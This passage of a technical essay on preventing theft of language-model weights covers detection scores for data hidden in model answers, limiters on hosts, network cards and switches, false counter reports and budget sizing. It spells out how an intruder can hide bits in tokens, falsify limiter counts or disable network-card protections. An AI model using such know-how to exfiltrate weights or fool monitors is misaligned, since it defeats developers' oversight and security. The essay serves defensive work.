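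Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested one such score in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. The score starts at 1 and can rise after an answer with a mismatch that rounding rarely causes, or fall after an answer without one. An alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the earlier paper.

The chance that this score ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, as long as honest traffic keeps behaving as it did when the defender calibrated the score. A cumulative-sum test will always raise a false alarm eventually.

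The first test used a simulated thief who didn't know the seed. For each of four models, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues drew 1,000 sequences of 250 answers from their recorded data. The score detected the thief in every sequence, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. They also tried the three token classes with an alarm at the first dangerous token. That alarm went off in every honest sequence and missed every theft. This isn't quite a fair test of the earlier proposal, which didn't recommend a rule for combining tokens, but it shows why alarms on single tokens are impractical. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.01% per token, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would set one off.

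A thief who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can confine the hidden data to tokens that rounding might have changed anyway. The table gives some results for such a thief. The score raised no false alarms in these tests either.

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Thefts caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0182 | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0357 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103 | 5.6% |
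| Qwen3-32B | 0.0258 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0464 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0304 | 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, like DeepSeek's. Their honest runs produced more mismatches, which made the thief harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that small rounding differences sometimes send a token to different experts, but four models are too few to establish this.

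A real service could probably detect more. The test's baseline for honest traffic came from only 125 answers, so the score includes a cautious allowance for the small sample. Even if a type of mismatch never appears in those 125 answers, the score has to allow for it in up to 5.6% of honest ones. With 12,500 answers, that would fall to about 0.06%. A large fleet also produces 250 answers in seconds. But pooling so many answers also makes the score sensitive to small innocent changes, such as a software update or a shift in what customers ask. As with correlated traffic, a cause that affects every host doesn't average out.

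The leaks that escaped detection are too slow to get a large model out soon, but fast enough for small secrets. At 0.0304 bits per token, a 256-bit encryption key fits into about six answers of a thousand words each.

### When the alarm comes too late

Monitoring can't replace the cap. The five exits listed earlier can together carry about 17 GB a second, so without a cap a thief could copy out the whole model in two minutes. If the defender needed one minute to detect the theft and cut the connection, half of the model would be gone. Rinberg and colleagues call this fast exfiltration and give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can intervene.

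Even with a cap, people may take longer to notice a theft than the defender expects. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors at data-labelling firms used a stolen key to reach Anthropic models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the access had been open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights. In the invented cluster, though, a three-week delay would give a thief using the whole budget slightly more than the 20 days needed to take the model.

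Monitoring can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to ai.rud.is, from May 2025 to April 2026 a setting at Anthropic switched off the classifiers for biological weapons on traffic from outside contractors, along with the log that would have recorded the classifiers' warnings. Those classifiers checked the content of conversations, and network monitoring may be more reliable. But an 11-month gap in network monitoring would be long enough for the 6 GB-a-day theft to finish.

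A hard cap, such as the one in the SL5 draft, keeps working in all these cases. The defender can also add a second, adjustable cap that an alarm tightens automatically. Rinberg and colleagues suggest slowing down customers or processors in proportion to the suspicious tokens they produce. In the invented cluster, an alarm could lower the daily budget from 100 GB to 70 GB while staff investigate. Customers use 60 GB a day on average, so they would have to wait on only about one day in 14. A thief who was using the other 40 GB would be left with about 10 GB a day and need 200 days instead of 50 to take the whole model.

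## Whether the count holds when the attacker controls the hosts

Every limit described so far, including a budget tightened after an alarm, works only if some counter still records what leaves. An intruder who controls a host may also control the counter on it. Host caps and shared budgets often use counters on machines the intruder has taken over, while a boundary cap uses a counter outside those machines. Monitoring may use either kind.

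### Six places for a limiter

The table lists where a defender can put a limit, starting closest to the model, and what an intruder must control to defeat each one.

| Place | Works against an intruder who controls | Fails against an intruder who controls |
|---|---|---|
| Host operating system | A program without administrator rights | The host's administrator account |
| Hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) | A virtual machine and its operating system | The hypervisor or the accounts that manage it |
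| Separate processor on the network card | The host's operating system, if it has no access to the card's settings | The card's own software or management connection |
| Rack switch | Every host in the rack | The switch's administrator account |
| Boundary device | Every host and rack switch | The boundary device's administrator account |
| Physical link speed | All hosts and all network software | The cable or its equipment, through physical access |

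An intruder with administrator rights on a host can defeat a rate limiter that runs in that host's operating system, and an intruder with those rights on 500 hosts can defeat all 500 limiters. Running the limiter in the hypervisor is safer, but a cluster that runs its models directly on the hardware has no hypervisor.

A rack switch identifies each host by the port its cable plugs into, so false addresses on packets don't affect the count. Like a limiter on the host, the switch has to exclude internal traffic from its count. If an intruder passes data to a second host over the internal network, the switch counts the data when that host sends it out. The total is still right, but the data is counted against the second host instead of the one it came from.

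The slow link described earlier needs no counter at all, so false reports can't weaken it.

### Limiters on the network card

A network card with its own processor, often called a SmartNIC, sits inside the host but can run outside the operating system's control. *SADRA* (2026), a design for controlling access to resources that machines share over a network, relies on this separation. The host submits requests to the card through a fixed interface and can't change the card's security settings or bypass its checks. *SADRA* cites AWS Nitro and NVIDIA BlueField as products that already keep security functions away from host software. The design checks permissions and doesn't limit data volume, but a token bucket that does could run in the same place.

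How well a BlueField card resists its host depends on how the operator configures it. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three modes:

- In **NIC mode**, the card works as an ordinary network adapter. On BlueField-3, its general-purpose processors are inactive. The BlueField-3 SuperNIC models ship in this mode.
- In **DPU mode**, those processors control the host's traffic, but NVIDIA still classes the host as trusted. By default, someone at the host's command line can switch the card back to NIC mode.
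- In **Zero Trust mode**, the operator can deny the host access to the card's hardware counters, firmware updates and port ownership. Nobody can leave this mode from the host's command line.

With the factory settings, a defender has either no separate limiter on the network card or one that an intruder on the host can remove. Even in Zero Trust mode, an administrator of the card's own operating system can lift the restrictions with one command, and NVIDIA lists no way to block that command. According to NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost* documentation, the tool for setting these restrictions works only on BlueField devices, so other cards need some other protection.

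The card must also count all the traffic. In DPU mode, the software on the card's processors may handle only the first packet of each connection and leave the rest to a hardware switch on the card. A counter in that software would miss most of the data, so the hardware switch has to enforce the limit.

*TNIC* (2025), a research design for a trusted network card, assumes a stronger attacker who controls the host's operating system and hypervisor and may try to reprogram the card. It also assumes that the card's manufacturer, supply chain and physical package are trustworthy. If an intruder has compromised any of the host's network software or applications, *TNIC* treats the whole machine as faulty. This is also a sensible rule for deciding which host counters to trust.

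Neither design tests an egress cap. No one appears to have published a test of egress limits on network cards in an AI cluster whose hosts are hostile.

### Keeping the host away from the weights

The SL5 draft also uses hardware separation inside each host, based on SC-49, a NIST control that requires hardware-enforced separation between security domains, which each organisation defines. According to CSF Tools' *SC-49*, the control isn't in NIST's Low, Moderate or High baseline, so an organisation could meet even the High baseline without it.

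The two domains in Thiergart and colleagues' work are the AI accelerator's secure environment and the host. The accelerator must stop the host from reading memory that holds sensitive data, and it controls this setting itself, so even an administrator on the host can't override it.

SC-49 could make a host less useful to a thief, though it doesn't limit bandwidth. Under the draft, data reaches the accelerator encrypted, and the accelerator encrypts it again before the host can read it. An intruder on the host would find only encrypted weights, which are useless without the keys. The egress cap would then mainly guard against intruders who had defeated the accelerator's protection or obtained the keys.

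Thiergart and colleagues say that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a protected environment in the host's CPU, and that current products can't stop an attacker from combining individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data. Hardware makers need years to develop stronger protections, so for now a defender should assume that an intruder who controls a host can read its shard of the weights.

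### What false limiters can add

An intruder who controls f of the N limiters that share a budget can make them report no traffic, ignore their shares or request leases they don't need. A compromised limiter can accept a lease of 20 MB and send 20 GB. The ledger will still balance, because it records only the bytes that limiters report. Better coordination can't prevent this, since the ledger and the honest limiters have no other information about what the compromised limiters sent.

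The damage depends on what still limits those hosts from outside the intruder's control, such as a switch port or the speed of the wire. If that outer limit allows each host a burst b and a rate c, then for a budget B over a period T:

bytes sent ≤ B + f × (b + cT)

The honest limiters together send at most B, and the false ones send the rest of the traffic. The table shows how much traffic false limiters can add in a day to the hypothetical cluster's 100 GB budget, ignoring bursts.

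| False limiters | 10 Gbit/s links only | 10 Mbit/s limit at the switch | 1 Mbit/s limit at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 TB | 108 GB | 10.8 GB |
| 50 | 1,470 TB | 5.4 TB | 540 GB |
| 500 | 1,470 TB | 54 TB | 5.4 TB |

The values in the first column stop at 1,470 TB because the cluster's five exits can't carry more. One false limiter can let out the whole 2 TB model in 27 minutes if only a 10 Gbit/s link limits the transfer speed.

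If the defender needs a week to find the intruder, the intruder can take 700 GB within the budget, which leaves 1,300 GB of the model. The cluster can tolerate 17 false limiters for that week without losing the rest if the limit at the switch is 1 Mbit/s, but only one if it is 10 Mbit/s.

This bound assumes that the intruder can't forge reports from honest limiters. If limiters pass on each other's figures without signatures, a compromised limiter could report that the whole cluster is idle. Each honest limiter might then allow the full combined limit, as can happen when limiters lose contact with each other. A compromised limiter can also take more leases than it needs, which leaves customers waiting. The ledger can prevent this by capping how much each host may hold, but that doesn't restrict the traffic a compromised limiter sends.

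A shared budget holds even when hosts are hostile if the ledger sends each lease to a switch port or an isolated network card, which counts the traffic. The hosts can still ask for leases they don't need, but even if all 500 are hostile, together they can't send more than the budget of 100 GB a day. That is the same limit as under a boundary cap, and the service can still use several exits.

### Research on false reports

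Little of the research on shared limits covers false reports. Raghavan and colleagues left adversarial conditions to future work. *Relay Mining* (2023), a paper on rewarding independent operators for answering requests, says existing work on distributed rate limiting assumes that no participants are Byzantine, meaning arbitrary or malicious in their behavior. No published test seems to have tried an AI cluster's egress budget with limiters that deliberately send false reports.

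An attacker can make the running total inaccurate even if every counter is honest. *A Simple and Robust Protocol for Distributed Counting* (2025) analyses an attack in which the attacker chooses where events happen and can see the published total. The attacker sends events to one site until the total changes, then moves to the next. A defender can avoid this problem by hiding the total from the hosts. The 80 GB alarm in the previous section also avoids it, because its bound holds however an attacker divides the traffic among honest counters.

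*NetFence* (2010), a defence against attacks that flood a network with traffic, has routers mark packets to show whether a link is congested. A malicious sender might hide the marks that would lower its limit, so *NetFence* raises the limit only after the sender presents a recent, valid mark showing no congestion. Without such a mark, the limit falls, so hiding congestion marks doesn't help the sender. An egress ledger could likewise renew a host's lease only after a switch has confirmed how much of the last one the host used.

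### Signed counts

Signatures can show that a count came from a particular device and that nobody changed it on the way. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) lists what a trustworthy count needs. The paper is about using GPU measurements to detect secret training, but its three requirements apply equally well to egress:

1. The monitor must read the counter through a path that host software can't alter. Otherwise, privileged software can simply return false values.
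2. A key held in hardware must sign each report, which must also include a fresh number so that nobody can replay an old, innocent one.
3. The device must prove that it is running the approved monitoring software.

The first requirement matters most, because a signature can be valid even when the count it covers is false. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) similarly notes that if someone may have modified both the host and the GPU's firmware, no measurement from them is certain to be genuine.

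A defender can also run the limiter in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose code and memory the operating system can't change. *STAR* (2026) does this for a service that limits requests from anonymous users. It divides its records roughly evenly among its servers, which avoids the delays of a shared database. A similar egress limiter could keep an accurate count even if an attacker controlled the operating system, but the attacker could still send packets that bypass the limiter. A switch would have to drop any traffic that the limiter hadn't approved.

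### Comparing counts along the path

Data leaving the cluster passes through a host, a rack switch and the cluster boundary. A defender can count it at all three points and look for mismatched totals.

Suppose the hosts in the invented cluster report sending 60 GB of answers in a day. From experience, the defender expects packet headers to add 2% and repeated packets 0.5%, so the switches should count 61.5 GB. Suppose also that some hosts send 6 GB of stolen weights without reporting it.

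| Counter | Total | Expected from the previous counter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 60.0 GB | | |
| Rack switches | 67.7 GB | 61.5 GB | +6.2 GB |
| Boundary | 67.6 GB | 67.7 GB | −0.1 GB |

The switch and boundary counts match, so the error is probably in the hosts' reports. If the intruder also controlled the switches and made them report 61.5 GB, the difference would still appear at the boundary, unless the intruder controlled that too.

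An intruder can also avoid a mismatch by reporting the stolen data as ordinary answers. But those bytes then count against the budget, and the defender can look for them in the recorded answers.

Honest counters can disagree for several reasons:

- **Encapsulation** wraps packets in extra headers as they cross the network. If each packet gains 50 bytes, 60 GB sent in 1,000-byte packets grows by 3 GB. In 500-byte packets it grows by 6 GB, so a shift to shorter packets could look like a 3 GB theft. Counting packets as well as bytes allows the defender to correct for this.
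- **Retransmission** sends lost packets again. A program that counts finished answers counts the data once, while a switch counts every copy. If 2% of packets need a second copy, the switches count an extra 1.2 GB.
- **Sampling times** may differ. If two counters cover five-minute periods that start ten seconds apart, about 3% of each period's traffic falls outside the other's. Over a full day, the same ten seconds hardly matter.

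*CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) compared counters over five-minute periods on a large, real network between data centres. The counters at the two ends of a link differed by less than 4% on 95% of links. Traffic into and out of a router agreed within 0.21% at 95% of routers. Estimates based on the hosts' reports were consistently 2% below the router counters, because some routers counted packet headers and the hosts' reports didn't.

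*Invariant Discovery for Networked Systems* (Hè, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) found that measurements at the two ends of a link matched exactly in barely a sixth of snapshots. On a production network, they agreed within a tolerance of at most 5% in 96.5% of cases. If the links to the invented cluster's 500 hosts behaved the same way, each check would flag about 17 hosts even when no theft was happening. A defender would have to look for differences that persist, or compare totals over a longer period.

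*CrossCheck* looks for errors in the data that operators use to route traffic. In simulations based on the production network, it detected 74% of cases in which the reports omitted 2–3% of the traffic and every case in which they omitted at least 5%. It also ran alongside the live network for four weeks without a false alarm and caught the one known error, a bug that had doubled the reported traffic.

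These errors were accidental, and an intruder would choose ones that are harder to find. *CrossCheck* corrects faulty counters by giving most weight to the value that most sources support, and Krentsel and colleagues found that links were harder to correct when the counters at both ends falsely showed zero. If an egress system used this method, 500 false host counters could override one correct boundary counter. The defender should instead give more weight to the counters that are hardest for an intruder to reach.

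A 5% tolerance would let 3 GB a day leave the hypothetical cluster unnoticed, enough to take the whole model in 22 months. The comparison should cover only external traffic, because the same percentage allows more data to go unnoticed when the total is larger. A switch that carries 100 Gbit/s of mixed internal and external traffic handles 1,080 TB a day, and even a 0.21% error in that total is 2.3 TB, more than the whole model.

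### Why samples miss small streams

Routers and switches can save work by recording only a sample of packets. The resulting flow records show which machines communicate and roughly how much they send, but they are weak evidence about small streams.

In the earlier example, an attacker steals 12 MB a day from each of 500 hosts, which is 8,000 packets of 1,500 bytes per host. If the switch records one packet in 1,000, the theft adds about 8 records a day to the roughly 80 that a host's ordinary traffic produces. Random sampling alone gives the total a standard deviation of about 9, so a host's daily count would not reveal the theft even if its ordinary traffic never varied. At one packet in 10,000, the theft from a given host leaves no record on about 45% of days.

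Samples work much better for the cluster's total than for individual hosts. At one packet in 1,000, the theft adds about 4,000 records a day to 40,000, and the standard deviation from sampling is only about 200. Ordinary changes in traffic still matter, but sampling is no longer the main problem. For individual hosts, the byte counters on switch ports are better evidence because they include every packet, and flow records can then help show where the data went.

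### Who can raise the limit

An intruder who controls network administration can change the limit without falsifying any count. If one account can configure the hosts, network cards, switches and boundary device, an intruder who steals it controls every limiter except the physical link. Giving each layer its own administrators and login system makes this harder, because the intruder must then steal several credentials.

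The SL5 draft requires two people to authorise critical operations involving the protected models. It doesn't specify whether raising an egress limit counts as a critical operation, but a defender should treat it as one. The limiter itself should check both approvals, each signed with a key on a separate physical device. If only a management program checks them, an intruder who can log in to the limiter can bypass the check.

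The defender could let one person, or an automatic alarm, lower a limit at once, but require two people to approve an increase and delay it by 24 hours. During that day, a thief could still send no more than the old budget of 100 GB, and staff would have time to question the change. The defender should also check the active settings regularly from a separate system, in case an upgrade has reset them.

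A limit that software can't raise protects the model even if an intruder has stolen every administrator's credentials. Examples include a slow link and a device whose maximum rate can be changed only by turning a key on the device. Software can still set any lower rate. If the hardware maximum is 10 Mbit/s, an intruder who removes the software limit can send only 8 GB a day more than the normal 100 GB.

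Someone with physical access could still turn the key or replace the cable. The SL5 draft requires two-person oversight in the areas that hold protected systems, and the same rule should cover the limiter. The draft also requires links between sites to have two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. Two limiters arranged the same way would keep a flaw or backdoor in one product from removing the cap.

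## How large the budget must be, over what period and for which sites

Even if no intruder can raise an egress limit, it gives little protection when customers need so much data that the defender has to set it high. A tight aggregate budget is practical only if a model's legitimate output is small compared with its weights. Developers of closed models rarely publish the size of either, so the available comparisons are estimates that differ widely.

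In his 2024 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expected a company's best model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training. He reasoned that if a model processed vastly more tokens in use than in training, its developer would have done better to spend more on training. Under a common rule of thumb, developers train on about 20 tokens per parameter, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits it closely, with 33 trillion tokens for 1.6 trillion parameters. If that model processed ten times as many tokens in use as in training, and a tenth of them were output, it would send out about 132 TB of text, some 150 times the size of its weights.

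Greenblatt was more hopeful because he expected developers to compress the text. For a hypothetical GPT-6, he assumed 100 TB of weights and enough output to give everyone on Earth a short book, or about 800 trillion tokens. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the compressed output would be 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. Greenblatt thought that rate unlikely without further measures. In a small experiment for the same post, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token. At 1 bit per token, the output would be as large as the weights.

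Greenblatt also made an estimate for GPT-4, based on a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. If a tenth came from GPT-4, the model produced about 2 trillion tokens in six months. As plain text that is roughly 8 TB, or 44 GB a day, compared with his estimate of 1 TB for the weights. The ratio of output to weights would be higher for cheaper models built for heavy use, because they produce more text and have fewer weights.

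Later estimates are much higher. In 2026 Rinberg roughly estimated that OpenAI produced 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model was about 1 TB. Rinberg and colleagues had used the same ratio of daily output to model size as an example in their 2025 paper on verification. A reader discussing the 2026 estimate online suggested 1 to 10 TB of output a day for each data centre, with models of 1 to 10 TB. The reader started from Google's total of about one quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025 and assumed sixteenfold growth in eight months.

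Growth was slower than that. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) gives a little over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month for May 2026. With the reader's other assumptions (a tenth of tokens are output, each output token takes two bytes, and ten data centres share the work), this is still about 2 TB of output a day per data centre. As plain text, at four bytes per token, it would be 4 TB.

Such totals probably overstate how much data leaves, because they include the model's internal reasoning. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, Gemini 2.5 Flash uses about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. Google's total also covers many models and products. A defender needs the figure for one site, which only the developer can measure. If a site sends 2 TB a day, a budget large enough to serve its customers cannot guarantee more than a day's delay in the theft of a 2 TB model. The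 invented cluster is an easier case because it sends only 60 GB a day.

### Pictures, compression and packet headers

These estimates are all for text, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also estimates how much data an average user might receive in other forms. The table applies those figures to the paper's assumed 100 million daily users and shows how many such users it would take to reach the cluster's 60 GB a day.

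| What each user receives in a day | Volume per user | Total for 100 million users | Users who would fill 60 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 KB | 3 TB | 2 million |
| The text and one image | 1.5 MB | 153 TB | 39,000 |
| Those and 30 minutes of speech | 30 MB | 3,030 TB | 2,000 |
| Those and 30 minutes of video | 1.16 GB | 115,500 TB | 52 |

Sending each user one image a day multiplies the volume of outgoing data by about 50. The paper therefore suggests running the language model on servers physically separate from those that send the finished pictures and sound to users. The language model would then send only text to the other servers, under a tight limit. The models that make the pictures and videos would need a looser limit, which would protect their weights less.

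The defender can set a smaller budget if answers are compressed before they leave, although a thief can also compress the stolen weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how far answers can shrink when both sides of the boundary hold the same small model. With add-ons trained on particular topics, real chatbot conversations shrank without loss to about a tenth of the size of their tokens, or roughly 1.5 bits per token. At that rate, the cluster's 60 GB of plain text would take up about 3 GB. A budget of 5 GB a day would then be enough for customers, and a thief would need 400 days to send out 2 TB. But the two copies of the small model must compute exactly the same probabilities, because a tiny rounding difference can make the rest of a message unreadable.

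Rinberg and colleagues also tried a method that sends out much less data. A small model outside drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, and a stronger model inside replies with only ten bits. On three harder tests, the small model then solved 7% to 38% of the problems that it had failed and a stronger model had solved. These results probably overstate the method's value, because the strong model could see the correct answers when it replied. The small model did about as well on those tests when it answered its own questions. For now, lossless compression is the more credible way to shrink a budget.

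The budget must also cover packet headers, because a thief might hide data in them. Every packet carries at least 40 bytes of headers, and chatbots usually display an answer as the model writes it, which can mean sending many small packets. A thousand-word answer is about 1,500 tokens, or 6 KB. If each token travels in its own packet, the headers add 60 KB, and the cluster's 60 GB becomes 660 GB. With ten tokens per packet, which Greenblatt thinks would make the service only slightly worse for users, the total is 120 GB. Greenblatt would write a new network protocol with much shorter headers and put many customers' answers in each message.

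### Headroom

Headroom is the part of the budget that legitimate traffic doesn't use. With a budget of 100 GB a day and 60 GB of answers, it is 40 GB, so a thief who leaves the service intact needs 50 days to take 2 TB. A thief who displaces all the answers has the full 100 GB and needs only 20 days, but no customer gets an answer in that time, and somebody would notice within minutes. There are choices in between. If S is the size of the weights, B the daily budget, L the legitimate traffic and q the fraction of it that the thief displaces, the theft takes:

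S ÷ (B − L + qL) days

Displacing a tenth of the answers shortens the theft from 50 days to about 43, which hardly seems worth the complaints.

The next table shows the effects of different budgets. The last column assumes, as before, that daily traffic has a correlation of 0.05 between hosts, which gives the total a standard deviation of 6.8 GB.

| Daily budget | Headroom | Theft that leaves service intact | Theft that displaces all answers | Days when customers alone exceed the budget |
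|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 GB | 5 GB | 400 days | 31 days | 1 in 4 |
| 70 GB | 10 GB | 200 days | 29 days | 1 in 14 |
| 80 GB | 20 GB | 100 days | 25 days | 1 in 580 |
| 100 GB | 40 GB | 50 days | 20 days | Practically none |
| 200 GB | 140 GB | 14 days | 10 days | Practically none |

Lowering the budget from 100 GB to 80 GB doubles the time a quiet theft takes and almost never affects customers. It does much less against a thief who doesn't mind causing an outage. Going below about 70 GB helps less and less, because a thief can hide data inside real answers without using any headroom. *Aggressive Compression* assumes that up to a tenth of a text's volume can carry hidden data. For the cluster, that is up to 6 GB a day, enough to steal the whole model in 11 months unless the defender checks the answers.

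Demand can outgrow a tight budget within months. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that Google's model APIs, which other companies' software uses to access its models, were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute in July, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*, reports nearly 32 billion by late October, about double the figure six months before. At that growth rate, the cluster's customers would fill the whole 100 GB in about four and a half months.

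The defender then has to raise the budget, compress more or turn customers away. If the budget follows demand automatically, say at 130% of last month's average, anyone who can generate traffic can push the limit up. The people who approve an increase should at least check that the numbers of paying customers and recorded answers have grown too.

### Why a shared total can be tighter

A defender can set a shared budget much closer to normal demand than the sum of separate caps. Suppose again that each of the 500 hosts sends an average of 120 MB a day, with a standard deviation of 60 MB. Separate caps have to leave room for each host's busy days. If each cap is set three standard deviations above the average, it is 300 MB, and the 500 caps add up to 150 GB. Even then, at least one host reaches its cap on about half the days.

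A shared budget needs room only for the cluster's busy days, when many hosts are above average at once. Let N be the number of hosts, m the average traffic of one host, s its standard deviation, r the correlation between any two hosts and z the number of standard deviations of room. The two totals are:

separate caps: N × (m + z × s)

shared budget: N × m + z × s × √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × r))

For the cluster, with z = 3 and r = 0.05, the shared budget is 80.5 GB, which demand exceeds about once in two years. For separate caps to be reached that rarely across the whole cluster, each would have to be about 393 MB, for a total of 196 GB.

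In the 150 GB arrangement, a thief on all 500 hosts can use 90 GB a day without disturbing customers and finish in 22 days. Under the shared budget, the same thief has 20.5 GB a day and needs 98 days. The shared budget's advantage depends on the hosts being busy on different days. If the hosts' traffic varied independently, the shared budget could be as low as 64 GB. If their traffic all rose and fell together, r would be 1 and the formulas would give the same total.

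### The same model at several sites

Separate caps cause the same problem when a developer serves one model from several data centres. Suppose three sites hold the invented 2 TB model and each has its own budget of 100 GB a day. Together they can send 300 GB a day, so a thief could take a third of the model from each site and have all of it in under seven days without exceeding any site's budget. If each site uses 60 GB of its daily budget for customer traffic and the thief uses only what is left, the three sites can send 120 GB of the model a day and the theft takes about 17 days.

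A developer who splits one stream of customers among several sites can set a lower cap at each. If each of the three sites handles 20 GB of the original 60 GB, each can have a cap of about 33 GB, and the total stays at 100 GB. An intruder who reaches only one site then needs 60 days instead of 20 to send out 2 TB. But developers often add sites because demand has grown, and then the caps can't shrink in proportion. Ten sites that each need 1 TB a day, the bottom of the online reader's range, could together send out 2 TB in under five hours.

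Fixed shares also work badly when a site fails, because the other two must take over its customers and each then needs 50 GB to keep the service's total at 100 GB. If the defender permanently sets all three caps at 50 GB to prepare for this, 150 GB can leave on an ordinary day and the guaranteed delay falls to just over 13 days.

A budget for the model across all sites avoids that. With only three sites, a ledger can lease each one its allowance for a whole day, so the sites barely need to communicate. If a site goes down, the ledger can reassign its share once the site's limiter has returned the lease or the day has ended. Reassigning it earlier could let both sites use the same allowance.

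Such a shared budget is worthwhile if one attacker could plausibly reach several sites and fixed caps large enough for customers would together let too much data out. An attacker is likely to be able to reach several sites if they use the same administrator accounts or the same software, because one stolen password or one flaw may open them all. If fixed caps add up to an acceptable total, they are simpler than a shared budget and have no ledger to attack.

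A limiter counts bytes and can't tell which model they come from. If a site serves five models under one budget of 100 GB a day, a thief can use all of it for one of them. To find the guaranteed delay for a particular model, the defender has to add up the budgets of every site that holds its weights, including research and backup sites:

delay = S ÷ (B₁ + B₂ + …)

A small model therefore gets little protection at a busy site. Under a budget of 100 GB a day, an attacker could copy out DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 865 GB in less than nine days. A developer with a small but dangerous model should therefore serve it from a separate enclave with a lower limit. The formula also applies to a model held in several of the enclaves that the SL5 draft describes.

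### Days, months and the life of a model

Rinberg and colleagues (2025) sort thefts by speed into those that finish before anyone can react, those that take days or weeks, and those that take months or years. A limit counted over one period can be nearly useless against a theft at another speed.

A budget set over a very short period needs a lot of headroom because traffic changes during the day. The cluster's 60 GB a day averages 0.69 MB a second. If the afternoon peak is twice that, a strict rate limit has to allow 1.39 MB a second, or 120 GB over a day. A daily budget averages the peaks with the quieter nights, so it can be 80 or 100 GB.

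Busy and quiet days also even out over a month. If days vary independently, the cluster's 30-day total averages 1,800 GB with a standard deviation of about 37 GB. A budget three standard deviations above the average is 1,912 GB, which leaves 112 GB of headroom. A thief who doesn't disrupt customer traffic would need about 18 months to take the model within that headroom. But a monthly budget must not be the only limit, because at the start of a fixed month a thief could send out almost the whole model in less than half an hour over a 10 Gbit/s link.

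A daily budget of 100 GB prevents the burst, and a sliding 30-day budget of 1,912 GB makes the quiet theft take 18 months instead of 50 days. Even a thief who displaces every customer can't finish within 30 days. But if traffic doubled every six months, as Google's API traffic recently did, the monthly margin would disappear in just over two weeks. A budget this tight therefore suits a service with a fixed set of customers better than one that is still expanding.

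Neither limit rules out a slow theft. If a model stays in service for 200 days, a limit of 100 GB a day allows 20 TB to leave, ten times the model's size. A cumulative budget never resets and counts everything that has left since the developer first deployed the model. If that budget is smaller than the weights, nobody can take a complete copy through the exits it covers, however slowly they copy it.

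The invented cluster can't have such a budget without compression, because its customers would use up 2 TB in 33 days. If the lossless method really reduced their traffic to 3 GB a day, 200 days of service would take 600 GB, and a cumulative budget of 1 TB would leave a comfortable margin. That would be the kind of guarantee Greenblatt hoped for, but it would still fail against a thief who first shrank the weights to 500 GB. A safe cumulative budget has to be smaller than the smallest version worth stealing, and the defender can only guess that size. Under weaker assumptions, a cumulative count is still a useful trigger for review. For example, when output since deployment reaches a quarter of the size of the weights, staff could check the recorded answers against the bytes that left.

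Retiring a model stops a thief from collecting more of its weights if the developer also deletes them from every host or moves them to storage with no network connection. If this happens after 200 days, a thief who takes 6 GB a day would have 1.2 TB, which is 60% of the model. To take the whole model in that time, they would need 10 GB a day, exactly the headroom under the 70 GB budget in the table above.

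A thief who finished copying a model on day 150 still has a working model after the original is retired. Parts of an old model may also be useful if its successor reuses some of the weights, in which case the successor's cumulative count shouldn't start from zero. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a very slow theft may produce a model that is no longer valuable. That is plausible if the thief is a commercial rival, who wants the newest model. It is less reassuring if the worry is that the model could help with weapons, because the release of a better model doesn't reduce that ability.

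Greenblatt suggests making old pieces harder to use by regularly rearranging the model's weights in ways that don't change its answers, for instance by reordering the units within a layer. Pieces stolen on different days then no longer fit together directly. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tested an attack on a related scheme. The attack made a rearranged layer usable again with little computation, although rebuilding a whole small model was much harder. Rearranging the weights may slow a thief down, but it doesn't justify resetting a cumulative count.

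### When the budget runs out

A budget with little headroom will sometimes run out on legitimate traffic alone, so the defender has to decide in advance what happens then. The strictest option is to drop traffic until the next period, which keeps the total within budget but gives customers errors. The gateway should refuse new requests shortly before the budget runs out and use the remainder to finish answers already under way. A half-sent answer uses up budget without helping the customer, and many programs retry the request when they receive one.

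Delaying the excess also keeps the total fixed. It suits batch work, such as summarising documents overnight, but an answer in a conversation is little use after a few hours. Demand must also fall below the budget at times so that the queue can shrink. If customers want 110 GB a day from a budget of 100 GB, the backlog grows by 10 GB a day, and after ten days new work waits a day.

If exceeding the budget only raises an alarm, customers notice nothing, but the budget no longer limits how much data can leave. An alarm-only threshold makes sense below a hard cap. In the cluster, an alarm at 80 GB and a hard stop at 100 GB would give staff some time to investigate before anyone loses service.

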